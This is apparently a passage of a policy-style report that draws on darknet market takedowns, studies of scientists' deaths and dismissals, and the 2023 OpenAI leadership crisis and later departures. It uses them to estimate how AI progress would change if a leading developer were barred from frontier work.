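In July 2017, the FBI closed AlphaBay, then the leading darknet market, without announcing that it was responsible. Many users fled to Hansa, a smaller market that Dutch police had secretly taken over. The police ran Hansa for 27 days, switched off the encryption of private messages and collected users' street addresses and other information. Then they closed the site and announced what they had done. The combined effort was called Operation Bayonet.

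van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018), in *Lost in the Dream?*, examined the 220 sellers who registered that July and August with a third market, Dream Market. They looked for earlier accounts with the same username or the same PGP key, a cryptographic key that sellers use to prove who they are. About half of the 220 came from AlphaBay, 2 percent from Hansa and 8 percent from both. (The paper's text puts the AlphaBay share at 40 percent, but its chart and its count of 131 identifiable migrants fit a half.) The remaining 40 percent had no traceable past.

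Sellers from AlphaBay mostly arrived soon after it closed. Their number leveled off in late July, just as sellers without a history became more common, probably because some Hansa sellers started over under new names. Starting over meant giving up their ratings, which are the main reason strangers send money to a seller in an anonymous market.

An ordinary closure destroys a website but leaves sellers' reputations intact, so they can carry them to the next site. After Hansa, a familiar name might lead the police to its owner, and the next big market might itself be run by the police. Quick recovery had depended on sellers' reputations and on users' shared habit of gathering at the next big market, and Bayonet damaged both.

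The evidence for this is weaker than the story suggests. Hansa was much smaller than AlphaBay, so few sellers would have migrated from it in any case, and some sellers without a history were probably real beginners. Most AlphaBay sellers who wanted to move may already have done so by late July. Van Wegberg and Verburgh followed the sellers for only about two months.

A longer study supports part of their interpretation. In *Identifying key players in dark web marketplaces*, dos Reis, Teytelboym and colleagues (2023) used payment patterns between 2011 and early 2021 to classify users as buyers or sellers. After Bayonet, the number of sellers active on several markets at once fell by 97 percent and stayed low to the end of the data. Buyers returned quickly, and more of them began to use several markets. Direct dealings between sellers, which may reflect wholesale supply, shrank but recovered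 in 2019 and 2020.

These data cannot separate the effects of the trap at Hansa from those of the loss of AlphaBay, because both happened in the same month. Careful sellers may also have begun to use a separate Bitcoin wallet for each market, which would make them look like different people. ElBahrawy and colleagues found that, despite the damage, total trading volume kept growing until late 2018, more than a year after the operation.

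By 2025, sellers could again move their reputations easily between markets. In June of that year, European police closed Archetyp, a market with more than half a million active users. Fares's *An archetypal drug market* describes how sellers reappeared on forums within hours. They signed messages with their PGP keys to prove they were the same people. Archetyp had encouraged this practice, which helped it attract sellers from markets that closed earlier. But Abacus, one of the first markets they moved to, suffered outages under the extra traffic and disappeared within weeks in what many users believe was an exit scam. It was probably worse for them than Archetyp had been.

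### What decides displacement, and how AI differs

Business moved quickly to new or existing rivals where demand remained, suppliers could move or be replaced, and a rival could expand cheaply. Darknet markets met all these conditions. Listing another thousand sellers costs a website very little, and new sites opened often enough to keep the number of markets roughly stable from 2014 on. In Mexico, demand was just as strong, but ports and border crossings are scarce, so groups fought over them.

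Frontier AI resembles both markets in that demand would outlast a leading supplier. If a court barred a leading developer, its customers would still want software written and documents analyzed, and many could switch to another company's model. Its engineers could also move to rivals. Unlike Hansa sellers, they would have no reason to hide where they used to work, since rivals would pay for experience at a leading developer.

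Anyone with modest technical skill can open a darknet market, but a frontier AI developer needs large data centers, many advanced chips and people who know how to use them. A newcomer couldn't put these together within two months, though existing rivals have already made most of the investment, and some are only a few months behind the leaders. Because entry is so expensive, the lead would probably pass to one of a few established rivals, and the field would be unlikely to fragment into dozens of small groups as the Mexican drug trade did.

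Those rivals might still have trouble serving everyone at first. Suppose the barred developer had answered 30 of every 100 requests, and the others had enough spare chips for 10 more. Until they added capacity, 20 requests would go unanswered, or prices would rise until customers stopped making them. If the rivals used research chips to serve the new customers, their progress would slow, at least temporarily. If they could rent the barred company's data centers, the shortage would soon disappear and the extra revenue could pay for more research. The effect would therefore depend on whether a court order froze the equipment or only stopped the company from using it.

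The studies of darknet trade measure how quickly customers find an existing product elsewhere. They provide little evidence of how quickly rivals would invent the next one, because a website can take over another's customers without discovering anything. If a leading AI developer were barred, its customers could switch to rivals within days, while the most advanced AI capabilities could go months without improving.

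The reason for a removal could also affect how rivals behave. Sales on Agora and Evolution fell after Onymous even though the police hadn't closed either market, probably because their sellers thought the same thing could happen to them. An AI developer would have the most reason to be similarly cautious if a court barred a competitor for practices the developer also used. If the ruling concerned something specific to the competitor, such as a disputed license, other developers would have little reason to change.

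The violence of Mexico's successor groups is a poor guide to AI, since companies can bid for staff and data centers and take their disputes to court. The loss of restraint is more relevant, because a leading developer may limit what its models do for customers, and engineers who leave for a company with looser rules would no longer have to follow those limits. As in Tijuana, the result would depend on whether the more careful or the more reckless side lost its leader.

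## Research fields after the loss of leading scientists

The leading AI developers are research organizations, so scientific fields that lost a leading scientist are a closer comparison than drug markets, which recover once buyers find another seller. A research field recovers only if someone keeps making discoveries. Economists have studied such losses in biology, industrial invention and the German universities. Several of them used early deaths, because a scientist's death usually has little to do with how well the field was doing. This avoids much of the selection problem in research on militant groups.

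### What collaborators lose

In *Superstar Extinction* (2008), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang studied 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly while still active in research, at an average age of 57. They followed 5,267 of the scientists' coauthors at medical schools, matched nearly all of them to similar researchers whose own eminent coauthor was still alive, and compared how the two groups' output changed.

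The economists weighted each paper by how often other researchers cite its journal, and found that the coauthors' output fell by 5 to 8 percent, with the larger figure counting all their papers. The decline was smaller but still statistically clear when they left out papers written with the dead scientist, so the loss of joint papers doesn't fully explain it. The decline took three to four years to become clear and showed no sign of reversing. The delay makes sense if coauthors first use up the scientist's last ideas and existing grants, which typically run for three to five years.

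Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas they could not replace. Coauthors suffered most when they worked on topics close to the dead scientist's or when other scientists had cited that scientist's work heavily. Interrupted joint projects seem a weaker explanation, because more than nine years had passed, on average, since a coauthor's last paper with the scientist, and frequent or recent collaborators did not fare clearly worse than casual ones. The scientist's help in winning grants does not seem to explain the loss either, since it was no greater when the scientist had ties to the panels that award grants at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Azoulay and colleagues admit, though, that they could test only some forms of favoritism, and that a star might, for instance, have had influence with journal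 editors.

This is evidence that a leading AI developer can speed up other developers' research, and it gives a rough idea of how much. Suppose that losing the leader slowed a follower by 8 percent, to a relative speed *s* of 0.92. If the follower started six months behind, it would reach the frontier the leader had reached after about six and a half months instead of six. Two years after the removal, the frontier would be about eight months behind where it would have been with the leader, compared with six if the follower had matched the leader's speed. The true slowdown could be smaller, because AI companies keep many of their methods from each other, while these scientists had worked together. It could also be larger, because a follower that trains on a leader's outputs depends on the leader more directly than a biologist depends on a former coauthor.

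### What outsiders gain

Most rivals of an AI developer have never collaborated with it, and scientists who had never collaborated with a leading researcher responded to that researcher's death quite differently from those who had. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, examined 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, some suddenly and others after an illness. The title alludes to physicist Max Planck's remark that new scientific truths prevail because their opponents eventually die.

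The economists needed to define fields without relying on who knew whom. They took each paper a leading scientist had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life, and used a search algorithm to find other papers on the same topic from their keywords, titles and abstracts. Each set of papers formed one narrow subfield. They then compared 3,076 subfields that had lost a leading scientist with 31,142 whose leading scientist was still alive.

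After the death, papers by the scientist's former collaborators fell by 20.7 percent in these subfields, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 percent. Collaborators had written only about 11 percent of the papers, so in a subfield with 100 papers a year, they would write about two fewer and other scientists nearly eight more, for a total of about 105. The measured overall increase was 5.2 percent, too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

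The counts do not show that the subfields did better without their leaders, because they leave out the dead scientists' own papers. Other scientists' papers first had to make up for that loss. The newcomers did not publish more in total, and their work in the subfield at least partly replaced work they would have done elsewhere. The deaths therefore changed what scientists worked on without increasing the total amount of research.

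The new work was unusually influential, though. Among papers by non-collaborators, the number in the most-cited 1 percent rose by 38 percent and the number in the next 4 percent by 26 percent, while the number of little-cited papers hardly changed. Most of the growth came from scientists who had done little or no work in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions and rarely overturned its accepted views, but they brought in ideas from elsewhere. The number of papers that cited nothing from the subfield rose by 14 percent, while the number that built on its earlier work did not increase.

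Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders had stayed away while the leading scientist was alive because they did not want to compete with such a prominent figure. Deliberate obstruction seems unlikely, since only three of the 452 scientists had sat on an NIH grant panel in their last five years and only three had edited a journal. Entry by outsiders rose by about 18 percent where the scientist had received more research money than the median, and by only 1 percent where the scientist had received less. The scientist's circle could also keep outsiders away after the death. Among subfields that had lost one of the more heavily cited scientists, entry rose by 22 percent where the research was loosely connected and by 7 percent where it was tightly focused. But these comparisons can't establish cause, and the difference between 22 and 7 percent is not statistically significant.

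A leading scientist can help people who share the leader's approach and discourage people who would try a different one. When the leader is gone, those who shared the approach slow down and the others become more active. Similarly, if a leading AI developer were excluded, a follower that had imitated it could be left with no example to copy, while a company with a different approach might find it easier to raise money and hire, because investors would no longer expect the leader to win.

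The field is more likely to gain from such a change when the old approach had little left to offer. In the life sciences, activity rose most in subfields where the star's own research had been losing momentum. Frontier AI is progressing rapidly in 2026, so a forced change of direction would probably slow it, at least at first.

Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their results to research that needs expensive, specialized equipment, where insiders who control access to it are likely to take over. They tried to test this on subfields that rely heavily on clinical trials, which need large organizations, and found effects of similar size, but had too little data for a firm answer. They leave open whether the results hold for research in companies. Training a frontier model requires far more money than most biology laboratories have, so an outsider with a good idea would need a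 rich backer to replace a leading developer.

### The value of a particular team

Most researchers at an AI company are not stars. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, used American patent and tax records to study more typical inventors. They paired each of 4,714 inventors who had died at 60 or younger with a living inventor of the same age who had applied for the same number of patents. They then compared 14,150 co-inventors of those who had died with 13,350 co-inventors of the living inventors.

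Eight years after an inventor's death, the surviving co-inventors earned about 4 percent (about $7,000 a year) less than they otherwise would have. Their patent output, weighted by citations and adjusted for the number of inventors on each patent, was 15 percent lower. The losses grew gradually, as one would expect if inventors continue to benefit from earlier joint work for a while.

The death did not harm people who shared only an employer with the inventor. In firms with fewer than 2,000 employees, these coworkers became slightly more likely to have a job and received slightly more patents, perhaps because they took over the dead inventor's position or resources. People who had worked with one of the co-inventors but never with the dead inventor were not clearly affected.

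Jaravel and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to team-specific capital, meaning skills and experience that are useful only with particular collaborators. Two engineers who have built ten systems together know which of each other's hunches to trust and who should check what. If they separate, they keep their general skills but can't use that knowledge with new partners.

When an inventor died, surviving co-inventors' total patents fell by about 9 percent, but their patents that didn't involve the dead inventor fell by only about 3 percent, so most of the damage came from the end of joint work. The decline was larger when the pair had worked together longer or more recently, and when the survivor had made a larger share of their inventions with the dead partner. It was similar when one partner worked at a university and the other at a company, so disruption at a shared employer can't explain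 it. The value of a partnership seems to have grown with practice rather than coming simply from a good match at the start.

The studies differ on how much close collaboration matters. Among inventors, closer collaboration strongly predicted a larger loss, but in *Superstar Extinction* casual coauthors lost nearly as much as close ones. Jaravel and colleagues suggest that the benefits of knowing a star may not depend much on how often the two work together. Their own data contain signs of such influence by top earners. Inventors in the lowest quarter of earnings lost about $6,600 a year when a co-inventor from the highest quarter died, while those in the highest quarter lost nothing measurable when a co-inventor from the lowest quarter died. Colleagues may therefore lose mainly a source of ideas when an eminent researcher dies, and mainly a working relationship when an ordinary one does.

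When a company closes, its researchers take their ideas to their next jobs, but they can keep their working relationships only if they move together. In *Teams and Bankruptcy*, Baghai, Silva and Ye studied what happened to American inventors when their employers went bankrupt. Bankruptcy resembles a court's exclusion of an AI developer more closely than a scientist's death does. It broke up teams, and inventors who had depended on teamwork went on to produce fewer and less influential patents. But inventors who had worked together were likely to join the same new firm, and those who did became more productive.

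Teams from a leading AI developer should be even easier to keep together than teams from a bankrupt firm. A bankrupt firm has usually been doing badly, so buyers may doubt the value of its staff. If a court barred a successful developer, its rivals would know which group had built its best model and could offer to hire all of them. A rival could also buy part of the company, which Baghai and colleagues found is another way that markets preserve teams. The damage would be greatest if five companies each hired a few members of every team. The field would keep everyone, but they would need time to learn to work with new colleagues.

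### Losing people and losing equipment

An AI developer could lose its machines, for example through a court order, without losing its staff, or the reverse. German universities experienced both kinds of loss. The Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists and others it considered politically unacceptable, and Allied bombing later destroyed research facilities. Neither the dismissals nor the bombing depended on how productive a department had been, so Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, could use both to estimate what people and buildings each contribute to research.

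Losing 10 percent of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, and losing 10 percent of its facilities reduced it by 0.05. A standard deviation measures how much output typically varies. If it were 50 papers, the department would publish 10 fewer papers after the first loss and two or three fewer after the second. The damage from dismissing scientists persisted in the long run, while the damage from bombing facilities did not.

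Many of the dismissed scientists continued their careers abroad, however, so other universities gained some of what the German ones had lost. A German department corresponds to the excluded AI developer, and the foreign universities correspond to its rivals. *Bombs, brains, and science* is therefore strong evidence that the developer would suffer for a long time if its researchers left, but weak evidence that AI research as a whole would.

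Waldinger found in an earlier study, cited by Jaravel and colleagues, that losing a coauthor of average quality reduced a scientist's publications by 13 percent in physics and 16.5 percent in chemistry. University colleagues who had not worked with the dismissed scientists did not suffer a similar loss. Inventors' deaths similarly affected their partners but not their other coworkers. A department's long decline presumably came mostly from losing the dismissed scientists' own work and failing to find equally good replacements.

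Evidence from Ukraine is consistent with Waldinger's earlier findings. *War and Science in Ukraine* (Ganguli and Waldinger, 2023) attributes most of the fall in the country's research output since the war began to the loss of people, and therefore recommends that reconstruction focus on helping scientists stay in research and return after the war.

Equipment that scientists built themselves can matter more than this suggests. Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026), in *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, examined about a hundred accidents, crimes, malfunctions and natural disasters that damaged laboratories in Europe and North America without killing or injuring anyone. They compared 244 laboratory heads who lost equipment or materials with 244 similar scientists elsewhere. The affected scientists published 16 percent fewer papers, or 18 percent fewer when weighted by impact.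 On average, they had not recovered after 20 years.

The lasting damage came from losing things the scientists could not buy. A fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz in 2002 caused about $4 million in damage, but one scientist considered the worst loss to be genetic strains that had taken 14 years to develop. Scientists who lost only equipment and materials available from suppliers had at most a temporary setback of about two years. In very old laboratories, those who lost only off-the-shelf equipment became more productive, presumably because the replacements were better.

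This helps explain why the bombed universities recovered. A department can rebuild its rooms and hire somebody with a different research program, even though the scientist who lost 14 years of work cannot easily get it back. Baruffaldi and Gaessler also found that heads of older laboratories often recovered by changing their research topic, since they had less reason to rebuild a specialized collection that was already becoming obsolete. They acknowledge that these scientists may also have recovered because they had more seniority, money or collaborators.

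Chips are expensive and sometimes scarce, but they are more like a microscope than like the lost genetic strains, because a developer doesn't make them by hand over many years. A developer's trained models, collected data and internal software are closer to the strains, except that they are files, which anyone with permission can copy perfectly. An accident is unlikely to destroy every copy, but a court order could put all of them out of use at once.

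The terms of such an order could matter more than the company's closure. If the order froze the models, a follower would have to catch up entirely through its own work. If the follower could buy the models and their training software, it could start near the old frontier and would lag only by the time it needed to understand what it had bought. Hiring the team that made them would shorten that time.

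### Whether a technology can be forgotten

The studies of deaths and dismissals all concern fields in which other scientists kept working. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, considered what would happen if everyone stopped. They argued from the history of nuclear weapons' development and spread, and from designers' recollections, that written documents do not contain everything a designer needs to know.

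MacKenzie and Spinardi's reasoning applies to any technology that depends on tacit knowledge. If work on the technology ends, experienced practitioners eventually retire without training successors. Books, equations and diagrams may survive, but later engineers would have to rediscover how to use them. The technology would then be uninvented in what MacKenzie and Spinardi call "an important (though qualified) sense".

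Engineers who try to recover a lost technology know that it once worked, whereas its inventors didn't know that it would. They may also have old documents, finished examples and better tools. MacKenzie and Spinardi write only that renewed development would share some characteristics of reinvention. Their argument is good evidence for a delay, but it doesn't show how long the delay would be or that the loss would be permanent.

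Forgetting is also slow. If 5 percent of the remaining practitioners retired every year and nobody replaced them, half would still be available after 13 years, and more than a third after 20. They might be out of practice, but they could still teach. A stop lasting a year or two would hardly affect this kind of knowledge.

People call knowledge tacit for different reasons. Sometimes an expert cannot explain what they are doing, as when a researcher senses that an experiment has gone wrong before knowing why. In other cases the knowledge could be written down, but nobody has done it. An organization that expects to close can record this second kind, perhaps with interviews or videos. An AI developer facing a lawsuit would normally have months to do this before a judgment, although its lawyers might object to creating so many new documents.

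The argument also depends on every practitioner stopping, or at least on nobody training successors. Excluding one AI developer, or even several, leaves skilled people at work elsewhere. The followers could find it harder to catch up without the leaders' tacit knowledge, but they would have their own experienced staff as well as documents. Forgetting how to build frontier AI becomes a serious possibility only if a worldwide halt lasts for decades. Even then, later developers could use surviving models to explain many training methods and write much of the code, which is help that no earlier technology left behind.

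### A field that loses a team but not its members

When a court bars a company from frontier work, most of its researchers can find another job. AI researchers already change employers readily, as the departures of several OpenAI founders show. Estimates based on scientists' deaths therefore probably overstate the damage such a ban would do through the loss of people's ideas. Unlike a biologist whose eminent coauthor has died, an AI researcher could still call a former colleague for advice or work with them at the new employer, subject to the duty to keep trade secrets.

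The field might slow more if the company survived and paid its researchers to stay than if it dismissed them. Suppose a court bars a developer with 500 frontier researchers from training stronger models but allows it to sell its existing ones. If 400 of the researchers move to rivals, those rivals gain experienced staff within months. If the company instead pays all 500 to improve its products, none of them contribute to the frontier. A company that pauses voluntarily and expects to resume has a particularly strong reason to keep its teams together.

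AI systems might also make the loss of people less important. They already write code and run experiments, so a researcher who loses two junior collaborators may be able to replace much of their labor with software. A collaborator's judgment about what to try next is harder to replace. When Anthropic tested this kind of judgment, its best model as of April 2026 usually proposed a better next step than researchers who had taken a detour, but seldom a better one than researchers who had chosen well.

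If the two kinds of moment were equally common, the model would win about 42 percent of the time. Its overall share is probably lower, since competent researchers presumably choose well more often than badly. On this evidence, a model in spring 2026 was a useful critic of experienced researchers but could not yet replace them. The tests also covered only single steps, whereas a research leader has to stay with a direction for months. Still, the models had become noticeably better at correcting detours since the previous November, so the need for human judgment may be shrinking quickly.

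Until models can replace that judgment, automation could make each remaining researcher more important. If a project that once needed 100 people now needs 10 to direct a large number of AI agents, losing two people removes 20 percent of those who decide what the agents should do, rather than 2 percent of the staff. Those two may also have worked closely together for years, and the loss of such partnerships did lasting damage among inventors.

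Eminent scientists' coauthors took three to four years to show a clear decline after losing them, and the harm to inventors' partners also built up slowly. AI followers trail the leader by only months, so one could pass the old frontier well before the loss of the leader's ideas slowed it down. The loss of the leader's tools would affect it sooner, because researchers who had used the excluded company's strongest internal model would have to work with their new employer's weaker one and would be slower until it caught up.

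## OpenAI after its chief executive was dismissed and founders left

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him five days later. This failed dismissal is the closest thing the AI industry has had to a test of succession. Other executives and researchers left OpenAI for good, and some founded competitors, including Anthropic, which is now a leading developer itself. Their departures show how far people from a leading developer get without the computers they used to work on.

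### Five days in November 2023

A nonprofit board governed OpenAI, and its independent directors owned no shares in the company. On Friday, November 17, 2023, the board announced that Altman was leaving because he had not been "consistently candid" with it. In the announcement, OpenAI (2023) named the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, as interim chief executive and predicted a "seamless transition". The directors had voted 4 to 0 to dismiss him. One director, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had written the others a report accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Piedmont Exedra (2026) described the report when Sutskever testified in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, another of OpenAI's founders.

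The board had prepared very little. According to GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit, the directors told Murati about the dismissal only the evening before. She warned Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard. By Friday night OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had resigned, along with its head of research and a few other researchers.

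By Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had drawn up the papers for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman, and were ready to file them on Monday morning. On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. That night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced he was prepared to hire Altman and key members of his team.

In a letter on Monday, OpenAI's employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. They wrote that Microsoft had offered all of them jobs (Silicon UK, *OpenAI Staff Threaten To Resign Over Altman Sacking*). By the end of the day, 747 of the 770 employees had signed (The Irish Times, *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, 2023). Sutskever had also changed sides, and Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust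 CEO Sam Altman* that he "deeply regrets" his role in the dismissal and would quit unless the board resigned.

Late on November 21, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

### Why the board gave in

The employees had a lot of money at stake. Part of their pay was unvested equity, a share in the company that they would receive only if they stayed for an agreed time, and it would be worth little if OpenAI collapsed. Microsoft calculated that absorbing the team and matching its pay and unvested equity would cost roughly $25 billion, or about $32 million for each of 770 people. The independent directors had nothing comparable to lose, so they were free to put OpenAI's mission before its value, but this also gave them little influence over people who cared about both.

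Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted for the dismissal, testified that Microsoft's offer "significantly increased the credibility" of the threat to leave and gave Altman more leverage, according to California Insider. Without the offer, hundreds of people would have had to find jobs separately, and few employers would have replaced their lost equity.

Nadella testified that he wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's company xAI, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that OpenAI's other investors were also pressing for Altman's return and that Microsoft signaled it would not stand in the way.

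The board also failed to find a successor who would take its side. Murati worked to bring Altman back while she held his job, and Shear threatened to resign unless the board gave him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Lopatto (2026) reported from Toner's testimony that the directors discussed merging with Anthropic and making its chief executive, Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI. Sutskever later told the court that he had voted for Altman's return because he feared the instability would destroy the company.

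Price's theory of militant groups implies that a legal company with money and written records should be able to replace its chief executive fairly easily. OpenAI had both but could not replace Altman. The employees' letter is weak evidence that his abilities were irreplaceable, however, because employees who cared only about their equity had as much reason to sign it as those who thought nobody else could lead. Altman also returned too soon for anyone to see how the research would have gone without him.

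The employees' threat to leave worked because the board could reverse its decision and wanted OpenAI to survive. A court that barred a developer from frontier work would have much less reason to yield, so employees who wanted to keep doing frontier research would have to leave. If nearly all of them moved together to a partner as well equipped as Microsoft, the lead could transfer within months.

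### Where the people who left ended up

Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with several colleagues in 2021. In March 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus model beat OpenAI's year-old GPT-4 on several standard tests. Anthropic has been at or near the frontier since then, and *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, an analysis by the forecasting company FutureSearch, calls it the top laboratory of 2026. None of the newer companies has repeated this.

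Sutskever left in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) a month later with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. SSI has raised about $8 billion and employs roughly 50 people, but it has released no model, product or paper, according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?*. One investor predicted a launch in August 2026, but nothing appeared. Some investors were by then thought to be pressing for progress toward a product, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*.

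SSI's position is hard to judge from outside. The chipmaker Nvidia invested in July 2026 after a rare look at its research, and the deal should give SSI about ten times as much compute, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). FutureSearch's median forecast is that SSI will have a frontier model in April 2031, but the forecast ranges from November 2027 to July 2039.

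Murati left OpenAI in September 2024 and launched Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. The company released its first large model, the open-weight Inkling, 17 months later. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) describes the model as "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed". Inkling entered a widely used index of general ability in thirteenth place among roughly a hundred models. It did better when people compared web applications without knowing which model had built them, scoring 1257. That was close to the 1260 scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released a few days earlier, but well behind the leader's 1333.

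In the final phase of training Inkling, Thinking Machines used data generated by existing open-weight models, including one from the Chinese developer Moonshot, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). A new company can therefore partly catch up by distillation (training on another model's outputs), even when it has never hired anyone from that model's developer.

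Meta, the owner of Facebook, set out to catch up by recruiting. In June 2025 it reportedly tried to buy SSI, which refused, and then hired Gross, who had been SSI's chief executive. That summer it also hired a group of researchers from OpenAI and made one of them, Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of its new superintelligence laboratory. A year later Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 on the same day as OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* still described Meta as playing catch-up. Hiring from the leaders evidently did not close the gap within a year, even though Meta had far more money and compute than any start-up.

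### Whether OpenAI slowed down

The dates of OpenAI's main numbered models give a rough picture.

| Model | Introduced | Months since the previous one | Departures in that interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 15 | None of those described here |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 34 | Anthropic's founders |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 29 | Sutskever, Murati, Meta's summer recruits |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 13 | Fidji Simo, a senior executive |

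The longest interval, the one before GPT-4, came after Anthropic's founders left, as one would expect if losing them had slowed OpenAI. But OpenAI also launched ChatGPT in that period, which reached 100 million users within two months. GPT-4 was also a much larger undertaking than GPT-3, so it might have taken nearly as long with the old team.

The interval before GPT-5 exaggerates any slowdown even more, because OpenAI released other important models during it. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, the month Sutskever left, and o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering, came out in September, the month Murati left. Meta's recruiting came only weeks before GPT-5, so any harm from it should have shown up afterward, but the next interval was the shortest of the four. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, as Simo was leaving, and GPT-6 Astra less than two months later. Brockman,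 by then back as president, called GPT-6 Astra a "generational leap", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026).

These intervals are a crude measure of OpenAI's speed because the company chooses which models get a new number. Nobody can observe how fast it would have moved if everyone had stayed, and its growing compute could easily have hidden a modest slowdown. Still, the dates make it very unlikely that progress stopped for long after any of these departures.

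### What people can take with them

California law makes it easy for AI researchers to change employers. In many places, a non-compete agreement can stop employees from joining or founding a rival for some time after they leave. Section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code voids such agreements with few exceptions, such as one for people selling a business. OpenAI, Anthropic and Thinking Machines are all based in San Francisco. Their employees may not hand over trade secrets, but a researcher who knows that an expensive approach failed is unlikely to try it again at the next company.

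Investors have been willing to back such people before they have anything to sell. SSI raised its first $1 billion three months after it began. Radical Ventures, an investment firm with a financial interest in the subject, counts more than 40 new AI laboratories that raised $40 billion over three years. *The OpenAI mafia* lists 18 companies founded by former OpenAI employees. It also shows how such a company can end up benefiting an established one. David Luan, a former OpenAI vice president, co-founded Adept in 2021. Amazon later hired Adept's founders, and Luan went on to run Amazon's laboratory for AI agents.

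A well-known founder can raise money quickly, but much less than the leading developers raise. FutureSearch expects the best-funded of six prominent start-ups to have raised $12.5 billion by the end of 2028, about a tenth of OpenAI's latest funding round. Its median estimates for the six companies' computing capacity at that date add up to about 1.7 gigawatts, while OpenAI's main building program is heading toward 10 gigawatts.

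Sutskever told the court, "If there is no funding, there is no big computer." Nadella testified that Microsoft couldn't build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, so it diverted scarce computing resources from its own AI teams, GeekWire reported from the trial.

Code, data and customers also stay with the company when someone resigns. Anthropic's founders had to replace all three, which probably explains much of the three years they needed to catch up. But by November 2025, Anthropic was projecting annualized revenue of $9 billion by the end of the year, according to Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025).

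Microsoft was an unusual destination for OpenAI's employees in 2023 because it already had much of what employees normally leave behind when they change companies. It ran the data centers OpenAI used and held a license to commercialize OpenAI's technology. It also had the right to place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI, where they could pick up tacit knowledge that a license doesn't convey. Nadella told the court that if OpenAI had imploded, the technology would not simply have disappeared.

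A court order that froze a developer's models and software would slow the field less if a partner could still use them under license. There may also be more possible successors, since Microsoft and OpenAI recently made their license non-exclusive.

### More competitors or thinner teams

The departures may have sped up AI progress by increasing competition at the frontier. Competition had already made Microsoft spend more. In June 2019 its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote that he "got very, very worried" when he looked into how far Microsoft was behind Google in training models. Nadella forwarded the email to his finance chief to explain why he wanted to invest in OpenAI, and Microsoft put in its first $1 billion the next month.

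Anthropic probably further increased investment in advanced AI. Microsoft had the exclusive right to provide OpenAI's cloud computing, so Amazon and Google could not have hosted OpenAI's main work at the time. Both invested in Anthropic instead. At least some of their money and data center capacity would otherwise have gone to less ambitious projects, although Google would surely have used part of the capacity for its own models.

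The departures may instead have slowed progress by spreading the same researchers and chips over more companies. Developers that keep their methods secret will often repeat each other's failed experiments. The people who left also lost working partnerships, and the inventors whose collaborators had died took years to replace theirs. If chips are scarce, each new developer also leaves fewer for the others.

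This effect seems minor for the start-ups of 2024 and later because they have so few people and so little compute. FutureSearch could verify only two former senior employees of the three biggest laboratories at SSI. The split between OpenAI and Anthropic matters much more because both now work at the frontier on a huge scale. The evidence in that case favors faster progress, since the split added a successful competitor without visibly stopping OpenAI.

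If competition does speed developers up, removing one would slow the rest somewhat, even if they hired all its researchers and rented all its data centers. The follower's relative speed would fall because it would have less reason to hurry. A developer that still had several close rivals would slow down only a little.

The departures may have moved careful people from one developer to another without making the field as a whole more careful. Anthropic's founders wanted to give safety more weight, and Anthropic's conduct in 2026 offers some evidence about whether they succeeded. But OpenAI lost some of its most safety-minded people. Sutskever testified that OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control extremely powerful AI, was doing "the most important work for the long term", and OpenAI disbanded the team shortly after he left. The directors who resigned in 2023 also had expertise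 in AI safety and governance.

Internal documents could help settle both questions, as they did for Microsoft's first investment. Emails about launch dates would show whether OpenAI shortened its testing or bought more chips because Anthropic was close behind. Contracts with cloud companies would show how much of Anthropic's compute came from new construction and how much another frontier developer would otherwise have used. On safety, it would be most useful to compare the practices OpenAI adopted because Anthropic had them with the research it dropped when people left.

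## Export controls on Huawei and Chinese AI developers

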